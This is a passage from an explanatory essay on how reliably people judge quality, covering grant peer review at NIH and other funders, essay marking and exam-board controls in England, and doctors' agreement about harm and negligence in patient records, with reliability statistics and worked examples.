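*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 proposals* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) analysed a much larger experiment, using proposals for the R01, NIH's main research grant. Each of 412 scientists reviewed three of 48 proposals, so every proposal had about 26 reviewers, enough to avoid the problem of false zeros. All 48 had eventually won funding, but the scientists reviewed half of them in their original, rejected versions. NIH's own scores for the set ranged from 1.4 to 5.7.

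For overall impact, the score that counts most, the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. These figures imply that the reliability of a single reviewer's score is about 0.08. Reviewers agreed even less about a proposal's significance, where reaching 0.5 would take 17 to 21 reviewers. They agreed most about the investigator, where the average of three scores had a reliability of 0.29 to 0.35. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers counted earlier grants and publications, which would be a reliable way to score people but not necessarily a valid one.

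Reliability is higher at funders whose data include weaker proposals. For *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed the 89,284 that met their criteria and had complete data. The Australian, Austrian and US National Science Foundation figures in the table below come from a comparison by Erosheva and colleagues.

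| Funder | Proposals | Quality range | Single-rater reliability | Averaged reliability (reviewers per proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NIH, 412-scientist experiment** | 48 | Eventually funded | 0.08 | 0.20 (3) |
| **Australian Research Council** | 2,331 | Best 78% | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 (4.2–4.3) |
| **Austrian Science Fund** | 8,329 | All reviewed | 0.26 | 0.50 (2.8) |
| **US National Science Foundation** | 150 | All reviewed | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 (3.7–4.2) |
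| **NIH, random sample** | 2,076 | All reviewed | 0.34 | 0.61 (3) |
| **AIBS** | 72 | All reviewed | 0.37 | 0.64 (3) |
| **Foundation Dam, Norway** | 1,716 | All reviewed | 0.18 | 0.50 (4.6) |
| **Research Council of Norway** | 21,627 | All reviewed | 0.23 | 0.50 (3.5) |
| **Kavli Trust, Norway** | 297 | All reviewed | 0.26 | 0.61 (4.5) |
| **Norwegian Cancer Society** | 1,050 | All reviewed | 0.29 | 0.65 (4.7) |

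Across the full range, one grant reviewer is about as reliable as one conference reviewer, whose reliability the NeurIPS experiments suggest is near 0.3. Whether the average scores are reliable enough depends partly on the convention used. Erosheva and colleagues follow a rule of thumb that calls 0.60 to 0.74 good, while Hesselberg and colleagues call only 0.75 and above good. The funders use three to five reviewers per proposal. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.75 would take 8 at the Cancer Society, 9 at Kavli, 11 at the Research Council and 14 at Dam, or 15 according to the article's discussion.

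Dam is a real case of range restriction. Its scores had the narrowest spread of the four, so small disagreements were enough to change the order of proposals. Its reviewers deviated least from a proposal's average, by only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, but they had the lowest single-rater reliability.

A similar difference in measures may explain why Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, reported high agreement among reviewers of European Union fellowships and training grants. They measured agreement by how far scores deviated from their average, and they suggest that agreement was high partly because the proposals were generally good. When proposals are uniformly good, scores can deviate little and still have a low ICC.

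### Which reviewers and procedures agreed more

Hesselberg and colleagues registered 15 predictions about agreement before analysing the data. The results supported four, pointed in the opposite direction on four and were inconclusive on seven. They measured disagreement as the distance between a reviewer's score and the proposal's average score. Overall, that distance was 0.57 points.

| Difference compared | Associated change in disagreement |
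|---|---|
| **Reviewers chosen for subject expertise, rather than general panel members** | +15% |
| **Humanities, rather than mathematics and natural sciences** | +13% |
| **Ten years later** | −12% |
| **In-depth review, rather than ordinary panel review** | −6% |
| **All reviewers of the same gender, rather than an even split** | −2% |
| **More varied grant sizes within a programme (by one standard deviation)** | −2% |
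| **More varied reviewer ages (by one standard deviation)** | +1% |
| **More young reviewers** | None detected |
| **Larger grant requested** | None detected |

Even the largest of these is only 0.09 of a point. The comparisons are also observational. Subject experts disagreed more, for instance, but funders may have sent them the most complex proposals. The difference between fields comes almost entirely from one funder, the Research Council, and conflicts with the Austrian data, in which the humanities had the highest reliability. Age is a poor measure of experience, so finding no effect of young reviewers does not show that experience is irrelevant.

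Stable differences between reviewers accounted for just 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. That figure mixes severity with inconsistency, because both a harsh reviewer and an erratic one can be far from the average. Adjusting each reviewer's scores for leniency and strictness, a more direct test of severity, reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. As at NeurIPS, most of the disagreement depended on the particular pairing of reviewer and proposal. Hesselberg and colleagues therefore expect little from interventions aimed at reviewers alone. They put more hope in clearer criteria and structured review forms, though they expect only small gains from these too.

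A reviewer's severity can still change funding decisions, because a small shift in score can move a borderline proposal across the funding line. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) cites a statistical model of 18,959 NIH proposals in which reviewer bias influenced as many as a quarter of funding decisions.

### How many of the wrong proposals get funded

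The number of mistakes a funder makes depends on both the reliability of its scores and the share of proposals it funds. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and funds the 20 with the best average scores, and those average scores have a reliability of 0.50, as they do at Dam and the Research Council. If quality means the average opinion of an unlimited number of similar reviewers, the correlation between the scores and quality is √0.50, or 0.71. If scores and quality both follow a bell curve, about nine of the 20 funded proposals do not belong among the best 20. Choosing at random would lead to about 16 such mistakes.

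The same calculation for other cases gives these shares of funded proposals that do not belong among the best:

| Averaged reliability | Funder accepts 10% | Funder accepts 20% | Funder accepts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.20** | 71% | 59% | 35% |
| **0.50** | 53% | 43% | 25% |
| **0.75** | 36% | 29% | 17% |
| **Random choice** | 90% | 80% | 50% |

Mistakes are more common when funders are more selective, at every level of reliability, as they were with the papers chosen for talks at NeurIPS. A funder choosing 20 proposals from 100 would need three times as many reviews to raise reliability from 0.50 to 0.75, and would then avoid about three of the nine mistakes it would otherwise make.

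Many of the mistakes involve proposals close to the funding cutoff, so they lower the average quality of the funded proposals less than their number suggests. With a reliability of 0.50, the funded proposals achieve 71% of the largest possible gain in average quality over a random selection.

These error rates are minimums because they assume the scores are valid, and evidence on whether NIH scores predict results is mixed. *Does peer review choose the best science?* found that, among funded NIH grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. But Fang and colleagues conclude that the scores predict productivity poorly. Funders rarely know what rejected applicants would have achieved if funded, so most such tests also suffer from range restriction.

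### Panel discussion

Funders often bring reviewers together to resolve their differences. In a 2017 paper, Pier and colleagues tested whether this makes scores more reliable. They ran four mock NIH panels of 8 to 12 experienced reviewers, all drawing on the same 25 proposals. Three members of a panel scored each proposal in advance, and the panel then discussed the half with the best scores. After discussing a proposal, its three reviewers announced their final scores and the other members added their own.

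The results below use Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure mentioned earlier. The right-hand column compares the panels' average scores.

| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| **Before discussion, all proposals** | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| **Before discussion, only proposals later discussed** | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| **After discussion, the three assigned reviewers** | 0.55 | 0.10 |
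| **After discussion, whole panel** | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion greatly increased agreement within panels but did not make different panels more likely to agree with each other. Part of the increase came from the rules, under which members who had not reviewed a proposal in advance were supposed to score it within the range set by the three who had, and to tell the panel if they went outside it.

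Three panels gave one proposal, which the paper calls "Amsel", average scores of 3.0, 2.3 and 2.3 before discussion. After discussion, each panel had moved towards its own consensus, and the averages were 5.0, 2.6 and 2.1.

Pier and colleagues go further and conclude that discussion made panels disagree more. Their alpha for agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05, but the 0.23 includes weak proposals that the panels never discussed. Among the discussed proposals, agreement was near zero before and after. The gap between the highest and lowest panel averages did widen, from 0.7 to 1.3 points, for the 12 proposals that at least two panels discussed. Chance could explain this (p = 0.051), and so could the way panels chose what to discuss. Each panel took up only proposals with good initial scores, so those scores were bound to be close together. The evidence that discussion fails to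 bring panels together is stronger than the evidence that it drives them apart.

Video recordings of the meetings show some of the pressure to conform. In one case, all three assigned reviewers announced a score of 4. The chair remarked that 4 was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems, and all three changed it to 5, a worse score. The recordings contain 15 challenges of this kind. Panels with more challenges changed more scores, though four panels are too few to establish a pattern. The chair may well have been right, but a different chair might not have commented.

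A Finnish experiment from 2012 had a similar result. As Pier and colleagues describe it, Fogelholm and colleagues randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels that each judged the same 65 health research proposals, and discussion did not improve reliability. Both experiments match the NeurIPS result, where discussion barely changed the correlation between committees.

*Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, describes a national funder where scientists, patients and other stakeholders seemed to agree more after discussion. There was no second panel, so their agreement doesn't show whether another group would have reached the same view.

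### Partial lotteries

Some researchers propose accepting the noise instead of trying to remove it. In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder chooses at random among the rest. Forscher and colleagues discuss this option, and the 2018 NIH study team suggests it in Hamilton's article. A partial lottery would save reviewing effort, and simulations suggest it might speed up discovery by funding projects that reviewers overlook.

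A lottery would lower the average quality of funded proposals only to the extent that reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones. If they can't, it works as well as scoring and costs less. But if the combined score of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2, as in the 412-scientist experiment, choosing by score still captures about 45% of the possible gain in average quality over a lottery. Estimates near zero from a few dozen proposals can't rule out a reliability of 0.2.

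### Useful disagreement

Reviewers can disagree without either being wrong. A statistician might give a clinical trial proposal a poor score because the sample is too small, while a doctor gives it a good one because patients badly need the treatment. Both may be right, and together they tell the funder more than two statisticians would. Erosheva and colleagues note that funders may deliberately seek varied expertise, which can lower reliability but still improve decisions. This may partly explain why subject experts in Norway disagreed more, since experts know more of the issues on which informed people differ.

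Including different kinds of reviewers can change decisions considerably. At the funder that included patients and other stakeholders, only 13 of the 25 proposals with the best final scores had been in the top 25 after the first phase of review. Agreement statistics cannot measure whether this made the choices better, because that depends on what the funder wanted from the research.

This defence does not cover all the disagreement in the NIH studies. When two reviewers turn the same number of weaknesses into different scores, they may be using the scale differently rather than drawing on different knowledge. Useful differences can also make decisions unfair if one proposal happens to go to two statisticians and another to two doctors. Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement is valuable, but they consider a process unreliable if a plausible change of reviewers would probably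 reverse its decision. A funder can reduce that risk without losing the variety by giving every proposal the same mix of expertise.

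## How essay examiners raised their agreement

Conference and grant reviewers largely decide for themselves what a score means. Essay markers once did the same, and their marks varied widely. Exam boards responded by telling markers what to reward, training them to apply a common standard and checking them while they worked.

### Marking without guidance

In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of two pupils' English exam papers to 200 American high schools, where teachers marked them out of 100. According to Starch's *Educational Psychology* (1919), the 142 teachers in the analysis gave one paper marks from 64 to 98 and the other marks from 50 to 98. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) instead puts the ranges at 37 and 44 points, and reports that 22 teachers failed a paper that the pupil's own teacher had passed. Mathematics teachers also disagreed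 widely, with more than a hundred of them giving one geometry paper marks from 28 to 92.

A range overstates disagreement because it depends on the two most extreme marks and widens as more people take part. Half the marks for the second English paper lay between 75 and 85. Marks for a single paper also can't show whether teachers agree about which papers are better. Starch therefore had ten instructors in one university department mark the same ten papers. The marks he printed give a single-rater reliability of 0.63, about twice the figure for conference reviewers. The instructors' marks for the weakest paper ranged from 20 to 68, but all ten ranked it last. Without that paper, the reliability falls to 0.45 because the other nine were closer in quality.

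Starch also looked for the causes of the disagreement. Teachers in the same department differed almost as much as teachers in different schools. The harshest of the ten instructors averaged 13 points below the general mean and the most lenient 6 points above it. Adjusting for these differences in severity reduced the average deviation from 5.3 points to 4.3, which Starch considered a small gain. But severity accounts for about 38% of the variance that came from the instructors, compared with 16% for the reviewers at NeurIPS in 2014. Instructors who marked their own papers again, without seeing their first marks, were fairly consistent. Starch concluded that the largest cause was that teachers gave different credit for the same strengths and errors.

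Diederich, French and Carlton studied this cause directly in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961). They asked 53 readers, including English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, to sort 300 papers by first-year college students into nine grades. The readers were free to grade as they liked. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, close to the figures for peer review, even though the students' ability varied widely.

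The readers still had something in common, since by the Spearman–Brown formula the average grade from 53 readers with that correlation has a reliability of 0.96. Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis, which finds groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together. They found five such "schools of thought". *Review Essay* (Haswell, 2014) lists what the schools valued: ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and "flavor", or personal style. *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), an earlier and much smaller study, found a large shared element among 20 readers but only three weak groups, which may have arisen by chance.

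If readers disagree because they value different qualities, an exam board can reduce the disagreement by deciding in advance how much each quality counts. Cortes and Lawrence proposed something similar for conference reviewing.

### How large exams control marking

Some of the methods are older than the 1961 study. A 1922 letter in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Letters to the Editor* describes an examining board whose readers followed the same instructions and worked together for several days under supervision. The board had any paper near the pass mark read twice. *Notes on the Significance and Use of the Hillegas Scale* describes a set of sample compositions that 160 members of an English teachers' conference had ranked by merit, from high-school work up to passages by Hawthorne and Thackeray. A teacher could mark a new composition by finding the sample closest to it in quality.

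England's GCSEs and A levels, which pupils take at about 16 and 18, use more elaborate versions of these methods. Exam boards start with a mark scheme, which says what an answer must do to earn each mark or band of marks. Words such as "clear" and "effective" can be read in different ways, so essay programmes often add a sample essay for each level. Ofqual (2026), the exams regulator for England, says boards train all examiners to the same scheme before marking begins. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* describes the usual procedure, in which examiners meet to discuss real scripts and the mark scheme, then each sends in some marked scripts for a senior examiner to review and give individual feedback on. This review is a qualifying test, and similar checks continue during marking. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* says that an examiner who marks on paper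 and misses the agreed standard may have to stop, and someone else then takes over the scripts.

On-screen marking allows boards to check examiners more often. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, describes how boards mix answers that senior examiners have already marked into each examiner's work. These "seeds" typically make up about 5% of the work, and the examiner cannot tell them from ordinary answers. If the examiner's mark is too far from the senior examiners' mark, the board may offer guidance, require retraining or stop the examiner from marking. Boards can therefore catch an examiner who started at the right standard and then drifted.

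Some boards also have two examiners independently mark a sample of longer answers. If the marks differ, some of these boards use the second mark, which a senior examiner gives. Others use the higher mark unless the two differ by more than a set tolerance. The higher mark will be about 1.1 marks too high on average if the examiners' errors are independent and each have a standard deviation of 2 marks.

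Most answers have only one examiner, but on-screen systems usually send a candidate's answers to different examiners, which reduces the error in the total much as averaging would. Suppose an exam has four 25-mark questions and the marking error on each has a standard deviation of 2 marks, or 8%. If four examiners make independent errors, the total has a standard deviation of 4 marks out of 100, or 4%. If one examiner is equally harsh on all four questions, the errors add up instead of cancelling.

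Training without the other controls may achieve little. Brimi repeated the 1912 experiment in an American school district where teachers had spent at least two days learning a scheme of seven writing traits, such as ideas, organisation and word choice. The 73 teachers who marked one essay out of 100 gave it anything from 50 to 96, with ten giving it an A and six failing it. The standard deviation was 9.6 points, compared with about 6 and 7 for the two English papers in 1912, if those marks followed a bell curve. The essay argued against abortion, and Brimi accepts that teachers' own views may have widened the spread. The teachers also shared only a list of traits, which Brimi had asked each of them to turn into a rubric, so they could give the same trait different weights.

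### Agreement within one point

Essay programmes usually report exact agreement, the share of answers to which two markers give the same score, and adjacent agreement, which also counts scores one point apart. Rhead and colleagues reviewed international studies of answers worth about six marks and found that exact agreement ranged from 46% to 75% and adjacent agreement from 87% to 98%. On six-mark questions in seven subjects in England, they found that exact agreement was within its international range, with geography near the bottom, and adjacent agreement was within or above its international range. Neither measure changed much between 2013 and 2017.

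Adjacent agreement, meaning scores within one point of each other, looks impressive partly because it often happens by chance. Two readers who gave random scores from 1 to 6, using each score equally often, would match exactly on 17% of essays and come within one point on 44%. Real readers tend to avoid the extremes, which raises these figures. The table below assumes that both readers give the same mix of scores but assign them to essays at random.

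| Share of essays given each score | Exact agreement by chance | Within one point by chance |
|---|---|---|
| **All six scores equally often** | 17% | 44% |
| **3 or 4: 80%; 2 or 5: 16%; 1 or 6: 4%** | 33% | 79% |

With the second mix of scores, an adjacent agreement of 87% is only about 39% of the way from chance to perfection.

Rates of exact agreement do suggest that controlled scoring improved on the free grading of 1961. If the grades in that study roughly followed a bell curve across the nine levels, a correlation of 0.31 means that two readers gave the same grade about a fifth of the time. Rhead and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Supovitz, MacGowan and Slattery in which exact agreement on a nine-point scale was 55% to 72%. But the two studies used different tasks and students, and markers who bunch their scores together will match more often even if they can't tell good work from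 bad.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa treats a one-point difference and a five-point difference as equally bad. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) counts the square of each difference, so a three-point gap weighs nine times as much as a one-point gap:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between two readers' scores for the same essay / average squared difference if their scores were paired at random)

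Suppose three readers score the same five essays:

| Essay | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **2** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **3** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **4** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **5** | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Readers A and B differ by one point on two of the five essays, so their average squared difference is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 5, or 0.4. Pairing each of A's five scores with each of B's gives 25 pairs with an average squared difference of 2.8. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.4 / 2.8, or 0.86.

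Reader C gives the same set of scores as B but swaps the best and worst essays. A and C differ by three points on each of those two essays, so the average squared difference is 3.6 and QWK is −0.29. Exact agreement is 60% and ordinary kappa is 0.50 for both pairs of readers.

Like the absolute-agreement ICC, QWK counts a consistent difference in severity between examiners as disagreement, and the two measures usually give similar values. Both are lower when scores span a narrow range.

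### Correcting for severity

Starch corrected for severity by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. That works when every instructor marks every paper. In a large exam, a marker with a low average may be harsh or may simply have received weak essays. The many-facet Rasch model estimates severity and essay quality together:

log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = essay quality − task difficulty − marker severity − difficulty of reaching score k

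All the terms on the right share the same scale. Suppose a marker of average severity, choosing only between a 3 and a 4, is equally likely to give an essay either score. A marker one unit harsher would give it a 4 only 27% of the time. Once the model has estimated each marker's severity, it can calculate the score the essay would have received from an average marker.

The estimates are possible only if some essays are scored by markers from different groups. If two groups score entirely different essays, no one can tell from the scores whether the second group was harsher or had weaker essays. Shared seeds can provide the overlap. The model, like the recalibration of conference scores, cannot remove disagreements about particular essays. For Starch's ten instructors, a perfect correction for severity would have raised single-rater reliability from 0.63 to 0.73.

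### Choosing the better of two essays

Comparative judgement avoids the problem of severity by doing without scores. A judge sees two essays and picks the better one. After several judges have made many choices, a statistical model places the essays on one scale. The distance between two essays on the scale predicts how often judges will prefer one to the other. A harsh judge and a lenient judge can make the same choices, but judges who value different qualities will still disagree.

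Studies of English exams suggest that comparing or ranking answers gives results similar to ordinary marking. Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* reports that marking, paired comparison and ranking several answers at once all produced very similar rank orders. In *An investigation of standard maintaining in GCSE English using a rank-ordering method*, examiners ranked scripts containing long essays. They agreed closely with one another, and their ranking correlated highly with the original marks. These results support comparison and ranking as alternatives to marking, but they don't show that either method orders candidates more accurately.

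Comparing every possible pair would take too long, since 100 essays make 4,950 pairs. Adaptive systems save effort by pairing essays that seem close in quality, because a choice between an excellent essay and a terrible one reveals little. Critics object that this inflates the reported reliability. If all the essays were equally good, the judges would in effect be choosing at random. An essay that won its first few comparisons by luck would then be paired with other lucky winners, and the model would count each further win as a win over a strong essay. It would rarely be paired with the early losers, which would beat it half the time and bring its estimated quality back down. The estimates would spread out, and the usual reliability statistic would count much of that spread as real differences in quality.

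Supporters reply that the bias is small when the essays really differ and each is compared many times. An exam board can also check for the bias by having two separate groups of judges compare the same essays and correlating their results, since lucky wins in one group won't recur in the other. Pairing essays at random avoids the bias altogether but requires more comparisons.

### How often candidates in England get the definitive grade

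Rhead and colleagues used the boards' checks on examiners to estimate how often candidates get the "definitive" grade, the one that senior examiners' marks would give. They had 16.4 million marks from summer 2017, nearly all for seeds. For each question, they calculated the average difference from the senior mark and how much the differences varied. They then combined these across the exam to estimate how often the resulting error would move a candidate across a grade boundary.

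The chance of receiving the definitive grade for a whole qualification ranged from 96% in mathematics to 52% in combined English language and literature. *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers* (Tes) and *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* (Schools Week) report a similar contrast between subjects in earlier Ofqual data on single papers.

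| Subject | Unit graded | Chance of the definitive grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics (highest)** | Whole qualification | 96% |
| **English language and literature (lowest)** | Whole qualification | 52% |
| **French** | Single paper | About 95% |
| **Physics** | Single paper | About 85% |
| **History** | Single paper | Just over 62% |
| **English literature** | Single paper | Just over 50% |

Candidates are more likely to get the definitive grade for a whole qualification than for one of its papers, because errors on different papers partly cancel. The chance of getting the definitive grade or one next to it was above 95% in every qualification.

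*1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, estimates that about 81 in 100 candidates taking A levels in mathematics, further mathematics and physics receive three correct grades. For English language, English literature and history, only about 20 in 100 do. These estimates imply that the average accuracy per subject is about 93% in the first group and 58% in the second.

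Whether a grade that differs from the definitive one is wrong depends on the question. A mathematics answer is usually right or wrong, but two examiners may reasonably give an essay different marks. The boards record only one senior mark for each seed, and Rhead and colleagues say the percentages would be somewhat higher if other legitimate marks counted. The senior mark can also be mistaken, and when most examiners give a seed some other mark, they may be right. The percentages therefore measure agreement with senior examiners, which is only indirect evidence of correctness.

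The dependability of grades also depends on their width. If candidates are spread evenly and errors are small compared with the width of a grade, the share of candidates who get a different grade is roughly the average marking error divided by that width. An average error of 2.4 marks would change about 24% of candidates' grades if each grade is 10 marks wide, but only 12% if each is 20 marks wide. An exam that spreads candidates over more marks can therefore have wider, more dependable grades even if the marking doesn't improve.

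Rhead and colleagues warn that a board could artificially improve its figures by choosing seeds that are easy to mark. Some examiners may also remember a seed they have seen before, which would make marking look more consistent than it is. Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* reports that reviews prompted by formal complaints after the summer 2025 exams found marking errors in 198,880 of 513,045 exam components, or 38.8%. People are more likely to request a review when they doubt a mark, so those components are not a random sample. Correcting a mark also doesn't always change the grade.

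Inexperience is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. Ofqual says examiners have on average 10 years' experience of examining and 20 of teaching.

### Five markers and the same physics essays

University marking often has fewer controls. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five markers independently graded essays by physics students and AI systems on subjects such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Each script contained five essays of about 300 words, and markers graded out of 100 in steps of five points. All five had experience with the course. They had a guide to course content and possible ideas, but no graded sample essays.

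The five markers barely agreed on which scripts were better. The average rank correlation between two markers was 0.054, and the reliability of a single marker was 0.035 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.11). By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging all five markers' scores gives a reliability of only 0.15, and reaching 0.75 would take 83 markers.

Two markers' grades for the same script differed by 6.84 points on average. The standard deviation of all the human grades was 6.1 points, so if they followed a bell curve, two grades picked at random from the set would differ by about 6.9 points. Grades for the same script were therefore barely closer to each other than grades picked at random.

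Range restriction may partly explain the low reliability, since most grades were in or near the 60s. But grades this unreliable can't show whether the scripts were alike or the markers failed to see differences between them. The result also shouldn't be generalized to all university marking. In the same study, three markers used a reference solution to grade 1,151 answers to short physics questions, and all three gave the same mark 76.7% of the time. Most of those questions were worth only one or two marks.

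The study also shows that sample essays can teach a marker which grades to expect without teaching the marker to recognise better work. Yeadon and colleagues had five language models grade the essays, first with no guidance and then with the guide and five graded sample scripts. Without guidance, the models' grades were on average between 9.6 and 25.1 points from the mean human grade. With the guide and samples, they were between 3.0 and 5.9 points away. On these figures, a marker who gave every script a 66 would have been about 2.3 points away on average, closer than any of the models. The models' rankings of the scripts still had almost no relation to the human ranking, although the human grades were so unreliable that even a perfect judge of physics essays would have had trouble matching it.

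### What a narrow rubric leaves out

Rubrics raise agreement most easily when they focus on features that markers see the same way, such as spelling or the position of the main argument. Suppose an essay's quality depends equally on its ideas and its form, and the two are unrelated. In this example, single-rater reliability is 0.40 for readers who judge the whole essay and 0.91 for readers who use a rubric that covers only form.

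| Method | Single-rater reliability | Correlation with quality, 1 reader | 3 readers | 10 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole essay** | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| **Form only** | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The narrow rubric is slightly more valid with one reader because it removes so much noise, but clearly less valid with three, because averaging their scores cannot recover the ideas that the rubric leaves out.

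Some examples of this narrowing come from American schools. Brimi cites Elizabeth Kahn's study of 15 teachers who wrote a common rubric and exchanged papers to make their grading fair. Kahn found that the rubric mainly rewarded a rigid five-paragraph form and gave less weight to whether the essay was persuasive. In Brimi's own study, several teachers marked the essay down because its main claim came late. Brimi thought the late claim was a sound choice for a controversial subject, but the state's writing test discouraged it.

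The five qualities from the 1961 study have caused a similar dispute. Diederich later turned them into a scale with eight weighted criteria, which researchers used for more than two decades. Haswell was once among the critics who blamed the study for the simplified rubrics that followed it. Bob Broad charged that the study had set out to simplify and standardise the evaluation of writing. Haswell now thinks this criticism is partly unfair to Diederich, who meant the scale as a common vocabulary to help teachers resolve their differences. Diederich also disliked single marks and wanted schools to judge pupils on a folder of varied work.

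A board can also raise agreement by asking short questions with definite answers, which are much easier to mark consistently than essays, as the mathematics results show. Ofqual accepts that longer answers are harder to mark, but says they are valued in the exam system because they test important higher-level skills. It has therefore studied other ways of ranking longer answers, including comparative judgement.

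## Doctors judging errors in patient records

Doctors who look for errors in patient records have to judge whatever happened in the hospital, whereas an exam board writes both its questions and its mark scheme, so it can set tasks that examiners will mark consistently. Errors in the records are also rare, and the doctors usually know what happened to the patient afterwards.

### Implicit and explicit review

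Veeva's trial registration *Avoidable mortality case note review trial* describes implicit review as a trained expert reading the whole record and forming an overall judgment. In explicit review, the reviewer checks the record against criteria fixed in advance, such as whether a patient at risk of a stroke received a drug to prevent clots. Many studies use structured implicit review, in which a form guides the doctor through each part of the record but the verdict is still the doctor's opinion.

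The Harvard Medical Practice Study combined a fixed checklist with doctors' opinions. In *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) drew a random sample of records from 1984 at 51 hospitals in New York State. Nurses and records analysts checked about 30,000 of them for 18 warning signs, such as death, an unplanned return to surgery or an unusually long stay. About a quarter of the records, 7,743, had at least one sign, and two doctors independently read each of these.

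The doctors looked for adverse events, meaning injuries that came from medical care rather than the disease and that prolonged the stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. They rated their confidence on a six-point scale, and an average of 4 or more counted as a finding. They also judged whether the care had been negligent, meaning below the standard expected of doctors in their community. If they disagreed about an adverse event, a supervising doctor reviewed the record and decided. Brennan and colleagues estimated that 3.7% of hospital stays involved an adverse event and 1.0% involved one due to negligence.

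### Harm and preventability

A doctor judging whether care harmed a patient has to separate the effects of the care from those of the disease. Judging whether the harm was preventable also requires imagining what better care would have achieved. Not all preventable harm is negligent, because a competent doctor can make a preventable mistake.

At two of the New York hospitals, a second team reviewed every record that had shown a warning sign. These are the results for the 318 records:

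| Judgment | Both reviews found it | Only one found it | Neither found it | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adverse event** | 35 | 34 | 249 | 89% | 0.61 |
| **Negligence** | 4 | 21 | 293 | 93% | 0.24 |

The agreement rate is higher for negligence only because both reviews found none in most records. When one review found negligence, the other confirmed it 28% of the time on average, compared with 67% for adverse events. Brennan and colleagues add that kappa for negligence rises to 0.49 if even slight evidence of it counts. They were also reassured that the two reviews found similar totals, 13 and 16 cases of negligence, but two teams that wrongly condemned sound care equally often would also produce similar totals.

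Other studies found less agreement about harm. Thomas, Lipsitz and Studdert (2002) compared three independent reviews of 500 records from Utah and Colorado and found a kappa of about 0.40 for adverse events and 0.19 to 0.23 for negligent ones. In *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996), Localio and colleagues analysed 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 doctors. The two doctors disagreed sharply about whether an adverse event had occurred in 12.9% of cases, and both found one in only 10.0%. Doctors agreed most about wound infections and least about failures to diagnose or treat.

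Doctors also differed greatly in how readily they found adverse events. Even after Localio and colleagues standardised the results, one doctor found at least slight evidence of an adverse event in 9.9% of records and another in 43.7%. Experience in reviewing records tended to increase agreement. Goldman had concluded in an earlier survey of the research, *The reliability of peer assessments of quality of care* (1992), that doctors' agreement about quality was only slightly better than chance.

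In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012), 30 doctors each judged the same 319 reports of patients who had fared badly after leaving hospital. One doctor rated 7% of the cases as adverse events, meaning harm caused by medical care, and another rated 68% that way. All 30 agreed that seven cases were not adverse events, but they did not unanimously rate any case as an adverse event. The doctors' country, experience and attitude to patient safety did not detectably affect their ratings.

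For deaths, researchers usually ask reviewers directly whether better care would have saved the patient. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) measured the reliability of such judgments in two sets of records. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) did the same for 486 deaths in England that two doctors had reviewed. Values in the table are kappa unless marked ICC.

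| Study | Judgment | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Brennan and colleagues** | Harm from care | 0.61 |
| **Thomas and colleagues** | Harm from care | 0.40–0.41 |
| **Forster and colleagues** | Harm from care | 0.26 (median pair) |
| **Brennan and colleagues** | Negligence | 0.24 |
| **Thomas and colleagues** | Negligent harm | 0.19–0.23 |
| **Hogan and colleagues** | Avoidable death | 0.45 |
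| **Manaseki-Holland and colleagues, UK** | Preventable death | 0.27 (ICC) |
| **Manaseki-Holland and colleagues, US** | Preventable death | 0.23 (ICC) |

In studies that asked about both harm and negligence, doctors agreed less about negligence. Agreement varied just as much from one study to another. Forster and colleagues recruited doctors from many institutions who never had a chance to compare their standards, while the New York test involved only two teams. Most of the agreement figures for preventability and negligence are close to those for a single conference or grant reviewer.

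### Deaths at seven Veterans Affairs hospitals

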